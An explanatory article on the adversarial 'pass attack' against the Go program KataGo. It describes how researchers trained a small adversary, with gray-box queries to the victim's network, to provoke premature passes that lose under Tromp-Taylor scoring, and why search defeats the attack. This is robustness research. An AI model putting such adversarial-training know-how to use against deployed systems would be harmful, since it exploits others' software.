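# The pass attack on KataGo under Tromp-Taylor scoring

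## Go scoring and how KataGo chooses a move

The pass attack beats the Go program KataGo by getting it to pass before it has finished securing its territory. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 99% of its games this way against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. KataGo was then the strongest Go program available to the public. Most human players would have called the final positions easy wins for KataGo, but the opponent won because the researchers scored the games under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the usual rules for computer Go, which treat every stone still on the board as alive.

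### Stones, capture and territory

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, starting with Black. A stone stays where it was placed unless the opponent captures it. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a string, and the empty points next to a string are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy string captures it and removes its stones from the board. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so capturing it takes four moves if its owner doesn't defend it.

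In Go, each player tries to control more of the board than the opponent. Territory is the empty space that one player's stones surround. Under area scoring, which is used in China and in most computer Go, players get one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point in their territory. Japanese and Korean players use territory scoring, which counts territory and captured stones instead. The two systems nearly always produce the same winner. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives a bonus called komi, commonly between 5.5 and 7.5 points. The half point prevents ties. Wang and colleagues set komi at 6.5 in their games.

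Much of the endgame depends on stones that players could capture but leave on the board. Suppose White plays a stone deep inside solid black territory. The stone may still have all its liberties, but White cannot connect it to safe stones or build a group around it that would survive. Go players call such a stone dead. Black usually leaves it alone because both players can see that Black could capture it at any time.

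A player may also pass instead of placing a stone. Passing seldom makes sense until the borders between the territories are settled and no useful moves remain. Two passes in a row end the game. Human practice and the rules for programs differ on what happens next.

### How people finish a game and how programs do

After two human players have both passed, they agree which stones are dead, remove them, and count what is left. If they cannot agree, they play on until the position is clear, or a referee decides. A player can therefore pass with dead enemy stones still on the board at very little risk, because an opponent who insists that the stones are alive has to show it in further play, which gives the player a chance to capture them. Capturing every dead stone before passing loses no points under area scoring, but many opponents would find it rude.

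Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* reduces Go to ten short rules, none of which requires anyone to judge whether a stone is dead. An empty point *reaches* a colour if a path of adjacent empty points connects it to a stone of that colour. A player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points that reach only their colour. An empty point that reaches both colours counts for neither player. The game ends after two consecutive passes, and the score is calculated from the board exactly as it stands.

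Suppose Black has walled off a corner of 20 points that contains one dead white stone and 19 connected empty points. Two people would remove the stone and give Black 20 points for the corner. If both sides pass and Tromp-Taylor scoring applies at once, the stone stays on the board. Each empty point then reaches both Black's wall and the white stone through empty points, so none of them counts for either side. White also gets one point for the stone, which makes the result 21 points better for White than if the stone had been removed.

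Black can avoid this by playing four moves to capture the stone. Those moves put black stones inside Black's own territory, which doesn't lower Black's score under area scoring because an occupied point is worth as much as a surrounded one. (Under territory scoring, each move would fill in a point of Black's territory, which is one reason Japanese rules settle the status of stones by judgement instead.) The capture takes several turns, but at the end of a game Black has no better moves to make.

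In their comments on the rules, Tromp and Taylor offer a practical shortcut so that people need not play every game out to the last capture. After two consecutive passes, the players may end the game by agreeing which points to empty. If they don't agree, they can play on, and the game ends with the board as it stands after four consecutive passes. Taylor regarded the ten core rules as what a computer or game theorist needs, and the comments as addressing the convenience and impatience of live players. A program that follows only the core rules can't remove stones by agreement or resume play after two passes.

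Programs do without the shortcut because players can only agree on which stones are dead if both can already tell, and a program at the start of its training cannot. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, faced this problem with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go starting from random moves. They used Tromp-Taylor scoring in its training games and search because scores under the Chinese, Japanese and Korean rules are not well defined when a game stops before the borders are resolved. They went back to Chinese rules for its matches against other programs.

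David Wu, who later wrote KataGo, made the same case from a programmer's perspective in a December 2017 forum thread, *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, posting as lightvector. Wu wrote that the critical property of area scoring is that players can keep playing to capture all the dead stones without changing the result, so a computer can settle the end of the game without human help. This holds for a program that does capture them, but if a program stops early, the mechanical count can differ greatly from the human verdict.

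Some procedures soften this rule. KataGo's rules page describes a version of Japanese scoring designed for matches between programs without outside adjudication. After the first two passes, play continues through two clean-up phases, and the second compensates players for the moves they spend capturing dead stones. Under area scoring, the same page provides for no clean-up, and the program counts the board straight after the second pass. The *Computer Go Tournaments on KGS*, a series of events for programs on an online Go server, used a procedure closer to human custom. Programs that support it each submit a list of dead stones after two passes. If the lists disagree, play resumes, and after two more passes everything left on the board counts as alive. The organisers warn that a program without this procedure may lose won games, because the server may score its opponent's dead stones as alive.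 Passing too early was thus a familiar hazard in computer Go, and programmers had to guard against it in the tournament software or in the program's own play.

### KataGo's network and its search

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random play and using no human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the system, which is modelled on AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero. The paper's main training run produced about 4.2 million games in 19 days, too many for a human to judge. Those games used modified Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a player does not have to capture enemy stones in areas that are pass-alive, meaning safe even if their owner passes on every turn.

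KataGo's central component is a neural network that takes in a board position and produces several outputs. The policy head gives each possible move, including a pass, a probability. The value head estimates the chance of winning. Other heads predict details such as the final margin and which player will own each point at the end of the game. According to Wang and colleagues, these extra predictions are used only to speed up training, not to choose moves. They help because the final ownership of each point shows which region of the board the network misjudged, which a win or loss alone does little to indicate.

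KataGo can play with "no search", meaning that the network evaluates the position once and the move comes from the policy head's probabilities. Normally, though, KataGo first runs Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each step of the search, called a visit, starts at the top of the tree and follows moves downwards, favouring those that have led to good positions so far and those that the policy head rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the path reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the search adds it and the network evaluates it. The search then includes that value in the running average of every position along the path. When the visits are used up, KataGo chooses a move, favouring the candidates that received the most visits.

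Most values in the tree are therefore the network's estimates. But when a line of play contains two passes in a row, the game is over, so the program applies the scoring rules to the board and uses the true result instead. AlphaGo Zero's search did the same. A search that reaches the end of the game can thus use the score, which the network never computes on its own.

KataGo's value head is trained to predict who won the self-play game that a position came from. A value of 99% for a player means, roughly, that the player nearly always wins when KataGo plays both sides from positions like this one. It does not estimate what the score would be if the game ended immediately. In the example of the walled-off corner, Black might be ahead by 15 points once the white stone is captured, but behind by 6 if both players pass now. A value that makes Black a near-certain winner is correct, provided that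 Black goes on to capture the stone.

The policy head, for its part, learns to imitate the search. For each recorded position, the search leaves behind a distribution over moves, based on the share of visits that each move received. (KataGo first discounts visits that the search made only for the sake of exploration.) Write π(*m*) for the search's share for move *m*, and *p*(*m*) for the probability that the policy head gives to that move. Write *z*(*r*) for the actual result, equal to 1 for the result *r* that occurred and 0 for the other, and *v*(*r*) for the probability that the value head gives to *r*. Training adjusts the network to make the following sum small:

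−1.5 Σ *z*(*r*) log *v*(*r*) − Σ π(*m*) log *p*(*m*)

Wu adds terms for the extra heads and a penalty on large parameters. The first sum shrinks as the value head puts more probability on the result that occurred. The second is smallest when the policy head's probabilities match the search's. If the search gave 540 of 600 visits to one move, training pushes the policy head towards giving that move a probability of 90%. Each improved network guides the next round of searches, which produce better moves for the policy head to imitate.

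In Wu's main run, KataGo searched thoroughly on a quarter of the turns, with a limit of 600 positions per search at first and 1,000 later. On the other turns it searched quickly, with a limit of 100 and later 200. Wu kept only the thoroughly searched turns as training data, so the policy head learned to predict what a fairly deep search would do, including when it would pass. The policy head gives a pass a high probability in positions that resemble those where the search chose to pass, and it does not count the board to check whether passing would win.

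A network trained to imitate search can play very well and still be much weaker than the search itself. Silver and colleagues measured the gap for AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a 200-point advantage corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. The network alone, always playing the move it rated most probable, scored 3,055, while the program with search and five seconds per move scored 5,185. KataGo's policy head is also weaker without search, although it still plays better than nearly all human players.

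### Adversarial policies

A policy is any rule for choosing a move from a position. An adversarial policy is trained to beat a particular opponent, whether or not it plays well otherwise. The policy being trained is the adversary, and its fixed opponent is the victim. In Go, the adversary can only place a stone or pass, like any other player. It cannot alter the board that the victim sees or interfere with the victim's program.

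Self-play training gave some reason to expect that such an adversary would find little to exploit in a program like KataGo. A program trained against itself always faces an opponent that can exploit its mistakes, and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Practical training carries no such guarantee. Earlier researchers had found adversarial policies against programs trained by self-play, but those programs controlled simulated robots and performed well below human level, so the weakness might have been limited to poor players.

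A program that beats KataGo might simply be better at Go. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a circle of results in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the adversary. Greater overall skill cannot explain that pattern, which points to a specific weakness in the victim. They also tracked the compute used for training, to rule out the trivial "attack" of training a copy of KataGo for longer than the original.

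## How the adversary was trained

### What the attacker may do

In Wang and colleagues' threat model, which defines what an attacker may know and do, the adversary plays by the same rules as the victim. It can also give the victim's network any position, whether or not that position has come up in play, and read the outputs. It cannot read the network's weights, the learned numbers that produce those outputs. The researchers call this gray-box access. The victim never changes during the attack, so a weakness that loses it one game will still be there in later games.

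The researchers chose not to let the attack read KataGo's weights, although anyone can download them. This makes the result more general, because anyone who can run a copy of a program can use the same attack, even if the program is commercial and its weights are secret. It is also realistic to assume that the victim never learns, since developers often train a network once and release it unchanged.

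*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) introduced the approach with simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. The adversary won 86% of the time without ever standing up, by lying on the ground in contorted positions that made the runner move poorly. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner observed rather than by blocking its path. Training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the victims had needed.

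A fixed victim makes the attacker's problem much simpler. Let *T*(*s*, *a*, *b*) be the state that follows state *s* when the adversary does *a* and the victim does *b*. If the victim always draws *b* from the same policy *q*, its replies become part of the environment, like gravity in the simulator, and the adversary faces a one-player problem:

*T*′(*s*, *a*) = *T*(*s*, *a*, *b*), with *b* drawn from *q*(*s*)

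Any standard reinforcement learning method, which improves a policy by trial and reward, can search for the policy that wins most often against the victim. Gleave and colleagues used a method without look-ahead, which required only the victim's actions during actual games. The Go adversary looks ahead, so it must also query the victim's network about positions that exist only in its search.

The Go project began with a board position that Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, constructed by hand. Black is to move and has several disconnected columns of stones next to a large white group. Black can win with a simple strategy. If White plays between two columns, Black connects them immediately, and otherwise Black connects any two that are still apart. The columns eventually join up and surround the white group. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 48% of the games that Wang and colleagues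 first reported and 40% of those in a later version of the paper. They conjecture that the strategy is hard for KataGo because it takes many moves and a single missed reply ruins it.

A position like that would hardly come up in a real game. A player starting from an empty board has to bring it about against an opponent who is free to avoid it, and people disagreed about whether anyone could. In the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a summary of the research for general readers, Adam Gleave recalled that at the outset about half of people thought a vulnerability extremely unlikely to turn up, and the other half thought it too obvious to be worth demonstrating.

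### Victim-play and the curriculum

KataGo trains by playing against itself and learning from both sides' moves. Wang and colleagues kept most of this method but replaced one of the players with a fixed victim, a procedure they call victim-play. The adversary searches for 600 visits before each move, while the victim plays straight from its policy head. After the game, the training program keeps only the positions in which the adversary was to move, because learning from the victim's moves would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo. The adversary's network then trains on these positions in the same way as KataGo's, and the updated network plays the next games.

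Because all the adversary's training games are against one victim, its value head estimates the chance of beating that victim. It can give a high value to a position that any careful opponent would win, if the victim usually loses from there.

The researchers gave the adversary a small network. KataGo's networks are stacks of blocks, each made up of a few layers, and every layer computes a set of values, called channels, for each point on the board. The adversary's network has 6 blocks and 96 channels, while the strongest victim's has 40 blocks and 256 channels. Evaluating a position with the adversary's network takes about 1/48 as much computation. KataGo's main training run in 2019 had started with a network of the same size and switched to a larger one in less than a day.

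The researchers also turned off features that help KataGo teach human players, such as handicap games and random komi. A new KataGo network normally has to win at least 100 of 200 games against the old one before replacing it, but they dropped this test because training was stable enough without it. About 35% of the training games took place on the full 19-by-19 board and the rest on smaller boards, down to 7 by 7.

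The adversary's network started with random weights because copying the victim's weights would have broken the threat model. The researchers also wanted the adversary to explore odd ways of winning instead of becoming a somewhat stronger KataGo. But a random network loses almost every game against a strong opponent, and losses alone provide little information about how to win. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) had met this problem in chess in *Approximate Exploitability*. They trained a program from scratch to beat a fixed AlphaZero-style agent. The program learned to exploit a version of the agent trained on 50,000 batches of data, but failed against versions trained on 100,000 or more. They suspected that it never found a first win to learn from.

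Wang and colleagues helped the adversary learn in two ways. They kept KataGo's extra predictions of the margin and the ownership of points, which let the adversary learn something even from a heavy defeat. They also trained it on a curriculum of increasingly strong victims, drawn from the old versions of the network, or checkpoints, that the KataGo project makes public. The six checkpoints, numbered 127, 200, 300, 400, 469 and 505, all played without search. Once the adversary won more than half of its games against one checkpoint, training moved on to the next. Checkpoint 505, which the researchers call Latest, was the newest network with a reliable strength rating.

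The first victim, Checkpoint 127, was already a strong player. It is the best of KataGo's 20-block networks and had trained on 1.23 billion rows of data, compared with 2.90 billion for Latest. In later tests without search, however, it lost every game to a simple hand-written program that played random legal moves but passed whenever the victim had passed and a second pass would win. This probably explains how an adversary with random weights could start learning. Its early moves would have been close to random too, and its search could recognise a winning pass, so it could win games from the beginning, unlike Timbers and colleagues' chess program.

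The curriculum uses earlier versions of the victim, which is more access than the threat model strictly includes. An attacker who can run a copy of a commercial program would seldom have its earlier versions too, and would need some other way to make the first victim weak enough.

### Searching with the victim's moves

When KataGo searches, it has to decide at each position in the tree which branch to follow. In the simplest form of the rule, which Wu gives in the KataGo paper, it follows the move *m* for which this sum is largest:

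*V*(*m*) + *c* · *p*(*m*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*m*))

*V*(*m*) is the average value of the positions that the search has examined after move *m*, from the point of view of the player to move. As before, *p*(*m*) is the policy head's probability for the move. *N*(*m*) is the number of visits to *m* so far, and *N* is the total for all moves from this position. The constant *c*, which Wu set at 1.1, controls how strongly the search favours moves it has tried less often than expected from their probability. A move with no visits has no average yet, so KataGo uses the value of the current position, usually with a small deduction.

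Suppose the search has made 100 visits from a position. Move A has had 80 of them, with an average value of 0.60 and a probability of 0.50. Its sum is 0.60 + 1.1 × 0.50 × 10 / 81, or about 0.67. Move B has had 19 visits, with an average value of 0.55 and a probability of 0.30, so its sum is 0.55 + 1.1 × 0.30 × 10 / 20, or about 0.72. The search therefore visits B next, even though A has the higher average value. As B collects visits, the second part of its sum shrinks, so the search keeps choosing B only if its average stays high enough.

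KataGo applies this rule on both players' turns, using its own network for both. That makes sense in self-play, where the opponent is the same program. In victim-play, the adversary's search would predict KataGo's moves using the adversary's own small network and, as the visits add up, increasingly favor good replies for KataGo. The search therefore could not plan to exploit a blunder that only KataGo would make.

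The researchers therefore wrote a variant, adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS), that handles the two players' turns differently. In its basic form, A-MCTS-S (for "sample"), the search uses the formula only on the adversary's turns. On the victim's turns, it runs the victim's network on the position and draws a move at random using the probabilities from the network's policy head.

Suppose the victim's policy head gives a pass a probability of 90% in a position where the victim loses if both sides pass. An ordinary search soon finds that the pass loses and puts its visits elsewhere, so it rates the position as good for the victim. A-MCTS-S sends about nine visits in ten through the pass. When it then tries a pass in reply on the adversary's turn, the program scores the board as a win for the adversary. These wins raise the branch's average value, so the adversary steers towards positions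 like this one.

A-MCTS-S also changes what the search counts. In an ordinary search, *N*(*m*) is normally also the number of positions examined after *m*. A-MCTS-S counts a position only if it is the adversary's turn or the game is over, and it averages *V*(*m*) over those positions alone. The adversary's value head is never trained on unfinished positions with the victim to move, so its estimates there would be unreliable. After the last visit, the adversary picks its move at random, with moves that have higher counts more likely to be chosen.

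The policy head is an almost perfect model of a victim that plays without search. The only difference is that KataGo averages the policy head's output over rotated and mirrored copies of the board when it plays this way. A further variant, A-MCTS-S++, does the same averaging, so simulating the victim can take up to eight times as much computation.

If the victim does search, A-MCTS-S underestimates it, because the policy head alone makes mistakes that search would avoid. A-MCTS-R (for "recursive") instead runs a complete search for the victim at every position in the tree where it is the victim's turn. With the same settings as the real victim, this model is accurate, although randomness in the search can still lead the real victim to choose a different move. The computation needed to simulate the victim grows in proportion to the victim's visits, so against a victim with 32 visits, each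 simulated reply takes a 32-visit search instead of one evaluation. Wang and colleagues included A-MCTS-R mainly to find out how much the adversary could gain from a correct model. They trained the adversary with A-MCTS-S and used A-MCTS-R only in later matches against victims that search.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" also proposed training a copy of the victim's network to predict the victim's moves in games against the adversary. This would take no more computation per move than A-MCTS-S, but making the copy requires the victim's weights. An attacker without them could train a predictor from scratch, but would probably need tens of millions of observed moves or more because Go is so complex.

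Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Timbers and colleagues had already used the central idea, which is to have the adversary's search draw the opponent's moves from the opponent's own policy head. This worked in Go but not in chess. Timbers and colleagues' program learned to beat an AlphaZero-style agent at every level of search they tried, though it took longer to find the weakness when the agent searched more. It won by exploiting how the agent handled the end of the game. They noted that human players would have removed the dead stones and given the win to the agent. Wang and colleagues added A-MCTS-R and the curriculum of checkpoints, but they consider their results against a stronger victim to be their main contribution.

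### Results and cost

The first version of the paper, from November 2022, reports that the adversary won 999 of 1,000 games against Latest without search. For the final version, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues repeated the matches with settings closer to those of ordinary play, and the same adversary won 1,047 of 1,048. By then they called it the pass-adversary, to tell it apart from a later adversary that wins by other means.

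Latest is strong even without search. On the Go server KGS, programs that run checkpoint 469, a slightly weaker network, without search rank among players from the European top 100. The researchers also compared Latest with other programs of known strength and estimated its Elo rating at about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. The best human player had a rating of 3,845 at the time. The Elo estimate assumes that strength is transitive, so that a program that beats a strong player will also beat a weaker one.

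The pass-adversary badly violates that assumption. One of the researchers, a beginner weaker than 20 kyu, played two games against it and won both by a wide margin. Latest would easily beat such a player but loses to the adversary, which completes the cycle the researchers were looking for. The test put the adversary at some disadvantage, because its search used KataGo's network to predict the human's replies. The researchers nevertheless expect that an accurate model of the human would not have helped it, since this player knew not to pass early.

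In the first version of their paper, the researchers estimated that training the adversary took 0.3% as much compute as training KataGo, based on the number of training steps. In the final version, they measured compute in days on a V100, a graphics processor common in machine learning, and the estimate fell to 0.13%. The step count for the pass-adversary comes from FAR AI's *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website.

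| | Pass-adversary | Latest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 34.1 million | 11.8 billion | 0.29% |
| Training games | 91,800 | 56.6 million | 0.16% |
| V100 GPU-days | 20.4 | at least 15,881 | 0.13% |

The figure for Latest is an estimate. KataGo's records document 6,730 GPU-days for an earlier stage of training, and Wang and colleagues scaled this up in proportion to the total data used to train Latest. They treat the result as a lower bound because the later stage used larger networks and deeper searches. The true figure might be lower, however, if the later stage reused many more stored evaluations than the earlier one, which they could not rule out. The comparison also doesn't account for the adversary's access to an already trained victim. The adversary could train against that victim and look up its likely replies at every step of the adversary's search, whereas KataGo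 had to discover good play from scratch.

The compute used to train the adversary matters because, in a game like Go, the existence of a winning strategy is little evidence of how vulnerable a program is in practice. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one fatal line of play and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable in theory, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. They differ in how hard the winning strategy is to find. Latest without search does poorly by this measure, because twenty days on a single processor were enough to find one.

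### Overfitting to one checkpoint

The adversary's success didn't carry over well from one KataGo network to another. Wang and colleagues tested it throughout training in sets of 50 games, and for much of that time it won more than 90% against both checkpoint 127 and Latest. As training against Latest went on, its win rate against checkpoint 127 fell to about 22%. The curriculum never returned to an earlier victim, so training stopped rewarding tactics that worked only against that victim. The adversary's average margin against Latest kept growing even after it was winning nearly every game.

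In another experiment, the researchers trained one adversary to beat checkpoint 127 and another to beat Latest, then played each of them against both networks. Each adversary did better against the network it had trained against, whether or not the victim searched. The one trained against Latest did worse against checkpoint 127, even though checkpoint 127 is the weaker player. The researchers concluded that different checkpoints have their own vulnerabilities.

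Checkpoint 127 won nearly four in five games against an adversary that beats Latest almost every time, but it lost every game against random moves, so its wins don't show that it is hard to fool. Both networks can lose by passing too early, and they may differ mostly in which positions lead them to pass. An attacker who wants a 99% win rate still needs access to the exact network under attack.

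## How KataGo loses a game by passing

### The course of a game

Most of the pass-adversary's wins against Latest follow the same course. The adversary builds a wall around one corner of the board and lets KataGo spread over the rest. It also scatters stones across KataGo's area. FAR AI notes that KataGo could easily capture most of these stones and win decisively. But KataGo passes before doing so. The adversary passes in reply, which ends the game, and the adversary wins under the mechanical count.

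Someone posted an example game in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a thread on the Online Go Server forum, and an early reply was that KataGo, playing White, had won.

The scattered black stones change the count. A single black stone in an open region stops White from scoring any of the empty points there, however large the region is, because those points then reach both colours. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* describes a game in which three black stones deprive White of every empty point outside Black's corner. KataGo, playing White, could fix this by capturing the stones or walling them off from the rest of its area, but it passes before doing so.

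A single white stone in the adversary's corner, even a dead one, could make the empty points around it count for neither player there too. But in FAR AI's description, the corner contains none of KataGo's stones when the game ends.

The adversary can also choose when to end the game. If KataGo passes while still ahead under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the adversary can use the free move to place another stone and wait for KataGo to pass again. The adversary's search simulates KataGo's replies, which helps it anticipate a likely pass.

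*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* describes the adversary passing first and KataGo following. In their paper, however, Wang and colleagues describe KataGo passing first, and their measurements fit that order. They report that KataGo is one move away from losing after its last move, whereas a second pass would have ended the game.

On boards of 12 by 12 or smaller, the adversary sometimes plays around the edge instead of keeping mainly to one corner. It still wins by getting KataGo to pass early.

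### An invented example

The position below is invented, but its margins are close to the averages that Wang and colleagues report. Black is the adversary and White is KataGo, on the full board of 361 points with a komi of 6.5. Black holds a corner of 116 points, counting the stones of the wall and the empty points behind it. Outside the corner, Black has 20 scattered stones and White has 44 stones. The remaining 181 points are empty, and each reaches both colours. White passes, and then Black passes.

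| | Points | Tromp-Taylor count | Count with the scattered stones removed as dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black's corner | 116 | Black | Black |
| Black's scattered stones | 20 | Black | White |
| White's stones | 44 | White | White |
| Empty points outside the corner | 181 | nobody | White |
| Komi | 6.5 | White | White |
| Result | | Black wins 136 to 50.5 | White wins 251.5 to 116 |

Black wins by 85.5 points on the first count and loses by 135.5 on the second, a difference of 221 points. The empty points account for 181 of these. The 20 points under the scattered stones account for the other 40, because each moves from Black's score to White's.

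A lead on the mechanical count is easier to get than these numbers suggest. Suppose that neither side has captured anything or passed earlier. Black moves first, so when White passes, Black has exactly one more stone on the board than White. The stones nearly cancel out, and the empty points decide the game. Write *E*(B) for the number of empty points that reach only Black, and *E*(W) for the number that reach only White. Black's lead is then

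1 + *E*(B) − *E*(W) − 6.5 = *E*(B) − *E*(W) − 5.5

In the example, Black has 45 stones, 25 of them in the corner, which leaves 91 empty points there. White has no empty points of its own, so Black leads by 91 − 5.5 = 85.5 points, though six empty points would have been enough to win.

The attack is even easier for an adversary playing White. When Black passes, both sides have the same number of stones, so White leads by 6.5 + *E*(W) − *E*(B). While the board is still open and neither side has territory under the rules, White leads by the 6.5-point komi.

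The adversary can thus be ahead on the mechanical count for much of the game, long before KataGo has closed off any territory. It needs KataGo to pass during that time. In the example, KataGo could correct the count by playing on. Capturing each of the 20 scattered stones takes at most four moves, so White could capture them all in at most 80 moves if Black did nothing to save them.

White could also have won the example if one of its 44 stones had been inside Black's corner and all the empty points there had been connected. Those points would then have reached both colours, so Black would have scored only its 45 stones and White would have won 50.5 to 45.

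### What KataGo's network predicted

Wang and colleagues analysed 250 games between the adversary and KataGo's Latest network, playing without search. KataGo lost all 247 games in which it passed and won the three in which it did not. Three games is a small sample, but the adversary also lost every game when the researchers later prevented KataGo from passing early.

After KataGo's last move in each game, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of the games. Its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 27.9, when KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86.26 points.

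How bad this error is depends on when KataGo makes the estimate. Before it passes, a value near 100% is defensible, because KataGo still has time to capture the scattered stones. After it passes, the same value is wrong, because the adversary can win at once by passing too. The predicted margin is about what White would get in the invented example if the scattered stones were removed, so the network seems to evaluate the board as if KataGo had already captured them.

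Without search, however, the policy head alone chooses each move, so the value head does not cause the pass. The two heads share the network's earlier layers, so their errors may have related causes.

The adversary's network predicted the same games far better than KataGo's did. Wang and colleagues measured each network's mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and result, at the adversary's second-to-last move. It was 49,742 for KataGo and 3.18 for the adversary. The researchers attribute these errors to the value heads, but an error in a probability cannot be that large, so the figures must refer to the predicted margin. Their square roots give typical errors of about 223 points for KataGo and 1.8 points for the adversary. Most of KataGo's error is the same mistake repeated from game to game, because predicting a win by 134.5 points and losing by 86.26 is already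 an error of about 221. The adversary also predicted that it would win 98.6% of the games, and it won 98.8%.

The researchers conclude that neural networks have no fundamental inability to predict these outcomes. The adversary's small network is good evidence for that conclusion, but weaker evidence that KataGo's network should have predicted them too. The adversary had trained on thousands of games against this same opponent, and it made its prediction just before KataGo passed. A good prediction at that point requires anticipating the pass, which depends on how KataGo tends to play as much as on the board. KataGo's network, by contrast, had learned from games in which both players searched.

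Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network is so mistaken because games against the adversary look very different from its self-play games. In an interview reposted in Slashdot's *New Go-Playing Trick Defeats World-Class Go AI, But Loses To Human Amateurs*, Gleave likewise said that KataGo gets weaker the further a game is from those it saw in training. This makes an error likely but doesn't explain why the error should be a pass rather than some other bad move.

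Go players offered a reason for KataGo's pass in an online discussion of the paper by Wang and colleagues. One pointed out that White's territory looks settled and that no further move would gain White any points as humans count them. Another argued that the positions superficially resemble ones in which KataGo could safely have passed during training. A strong enough resemblance could lead the policy head to pass even though the mechanical count is different. David Wu tested the published positions and found that they tend to raise the policy head's probability of passing. His finding fits both explanations, which are compatible because the games as a whole can be unlike anything in KataGo's training while the final positions share some features with finished games.

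### Whether the trick is simple

The adversary's strategy sounds easy to copy when described in words. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether it was that simple, or whether the exact arrangement of the stones also mattered. The stones might form an adversarial example, an input that causes a neural network to make a mistake even though people see nothing special in it.

The pass-adversary does not beat KataGo through skill at Go, since a novice beat it. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, the novice was Tony Wang, one of the researchers, who won by 314.5 points as White and by 253.5 as Black. The games lasted 428 and 473 moves, more than the number of points on the board, because captures free points for new stones. Given those margins, the adversary finished with at most 26 points on the board in the first game and 50 in the second. Against an opponent who kept playing, it could not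 keep nearly as much territory as it has when KataGo passes.

The researchers also wrote four simple programs, inspired by the adversary's play, and had them play against KataGo:

- The *edge* player chooses random legal moves in the outermost ring of the board that still has room.
- The *spiral* player fills the same rings in a fixed counterclockwise order.
- The *random* player chooses any legal move with equal probability.
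- The *mirror* player copies KataGo's last move, reflected across a diagonal of the board, or plays the nearest legal move if that point is taken.

All four scripted players pass when KataGo has passed and a second pass would win. The edge player did best, winning 45% of its games as White against Latest without search. Checkpoint 127, the older network that the adversary first trained against, lost every game to both the edge player and the random player. But against Latest, the scripted players almost never won as Black, and their wins as White usually came from the komi. The adversary wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

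Wang and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the adversary has learned something subtler than the scripts. But none of the scripts deliberately walls off a corner, which is an important part of the adversary's strategy. By the formula above, a player with no territory is ahead as White and behind as Black, so a script could get KataGo to pass early when playing either colour and still win only as White. The win rates do not show how often KataGo passed early in the games that the scripts lost as Black. A fairer comparison would use a script that builds a closed corner and scatters stones elsewhere. The 45% result shows that a crude pattern of moves is enough to make Latest pass too early in many games.

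As a second piece of evidence, Wang and colleagues report that the same novice tried to copy the adversary's strategy after watching some of its games. He failed against KataGo with the settings the researchers used for training and testing. He succeeded only against NeuralZ06, a KataGo program on the KGS server that had friendlyPassOk switched on, a setting that makes KataGo pass more readily for the comfort of human opponents. NeuralZ06 held the high amateur rank of 8 dan and ran checkpoint 469 without search. The novice played White and won by 18.5 points under Tromp-Taylor rules, including 6.5 points of komi.

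His failure with the normal settings suggests that an approximate copy of the strategy isn't enough. The exact pattern of stones may matter, as the researchers suspect. But the adversary could also look up KataGo's likely replies before every move and steer towards positions where a pass was probable, which the novice couldn't do. Having the adversary play without these look-ups would help to separate the two explanations. One beginner's attempts are also weak evidence, and a stronger player who understood the scoring might have done better.

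Some people seem to have found similar tricks without any training program. In the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a former moderator of the server recalled a cheat who, a couple of years before, had used several accounts to exploit a bot by provoking it into passing too early. A second person had started doing the same before the moderator shut down the affected bots. Another user claimed to have found the trick against Leela Zero, a different strong Go program, more than a year earlier. Neither post gives the bot's settings, so the bots may have been as willing to pass as NeuralZ06. Wang and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had exploited KataGo's weakness before. The anecdotes, even if accurate, do not contradict this, because neither mentions KataGo.

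The adversary does poorly against checkpoint 127, even though that network loses to random moves. This is the best evidence for a subtler exploit, because the adversary should have beaten checkpoint 127 easily if a corner and some scattered stones were enough. It has probably learned which positions make Latest in particular pass, while also exploiting a general weakness that a much cruder player can exploit.

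## Why a small amount of search stops the attack

The pass-adversary beats Latest almost every time when Latest plays directly from its policy head. With search, Latest also considers the opponent's replies. The loss is only two passes away, so the search can soon reach the final position and score it exactly.

### How the search finds the loss

Suppose KataGo is White and has to move in a position where it loses if both sides pass. For simplicity, it has only two candidate moves. The policy head gives a 90% probability to passing and 10% to a move that starts capturing a scattered black stone. The network estimates White's chance of winning at 0.99 in every unfinished position.

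The first visit only evaluates the current position, so a search of one visit is the same as no search. The second visit tries White's pass. Black hasn't replied yet, so the game is not over, and the network again returns 0.99. On the third visit, the search follows White's pass again and chooses a reply for Black. If that reply is also a pass, the game ends and the program scores the board. White has lost, so the visit returns 0, and the average for White's pass drops from 0.99 to about 0.50.

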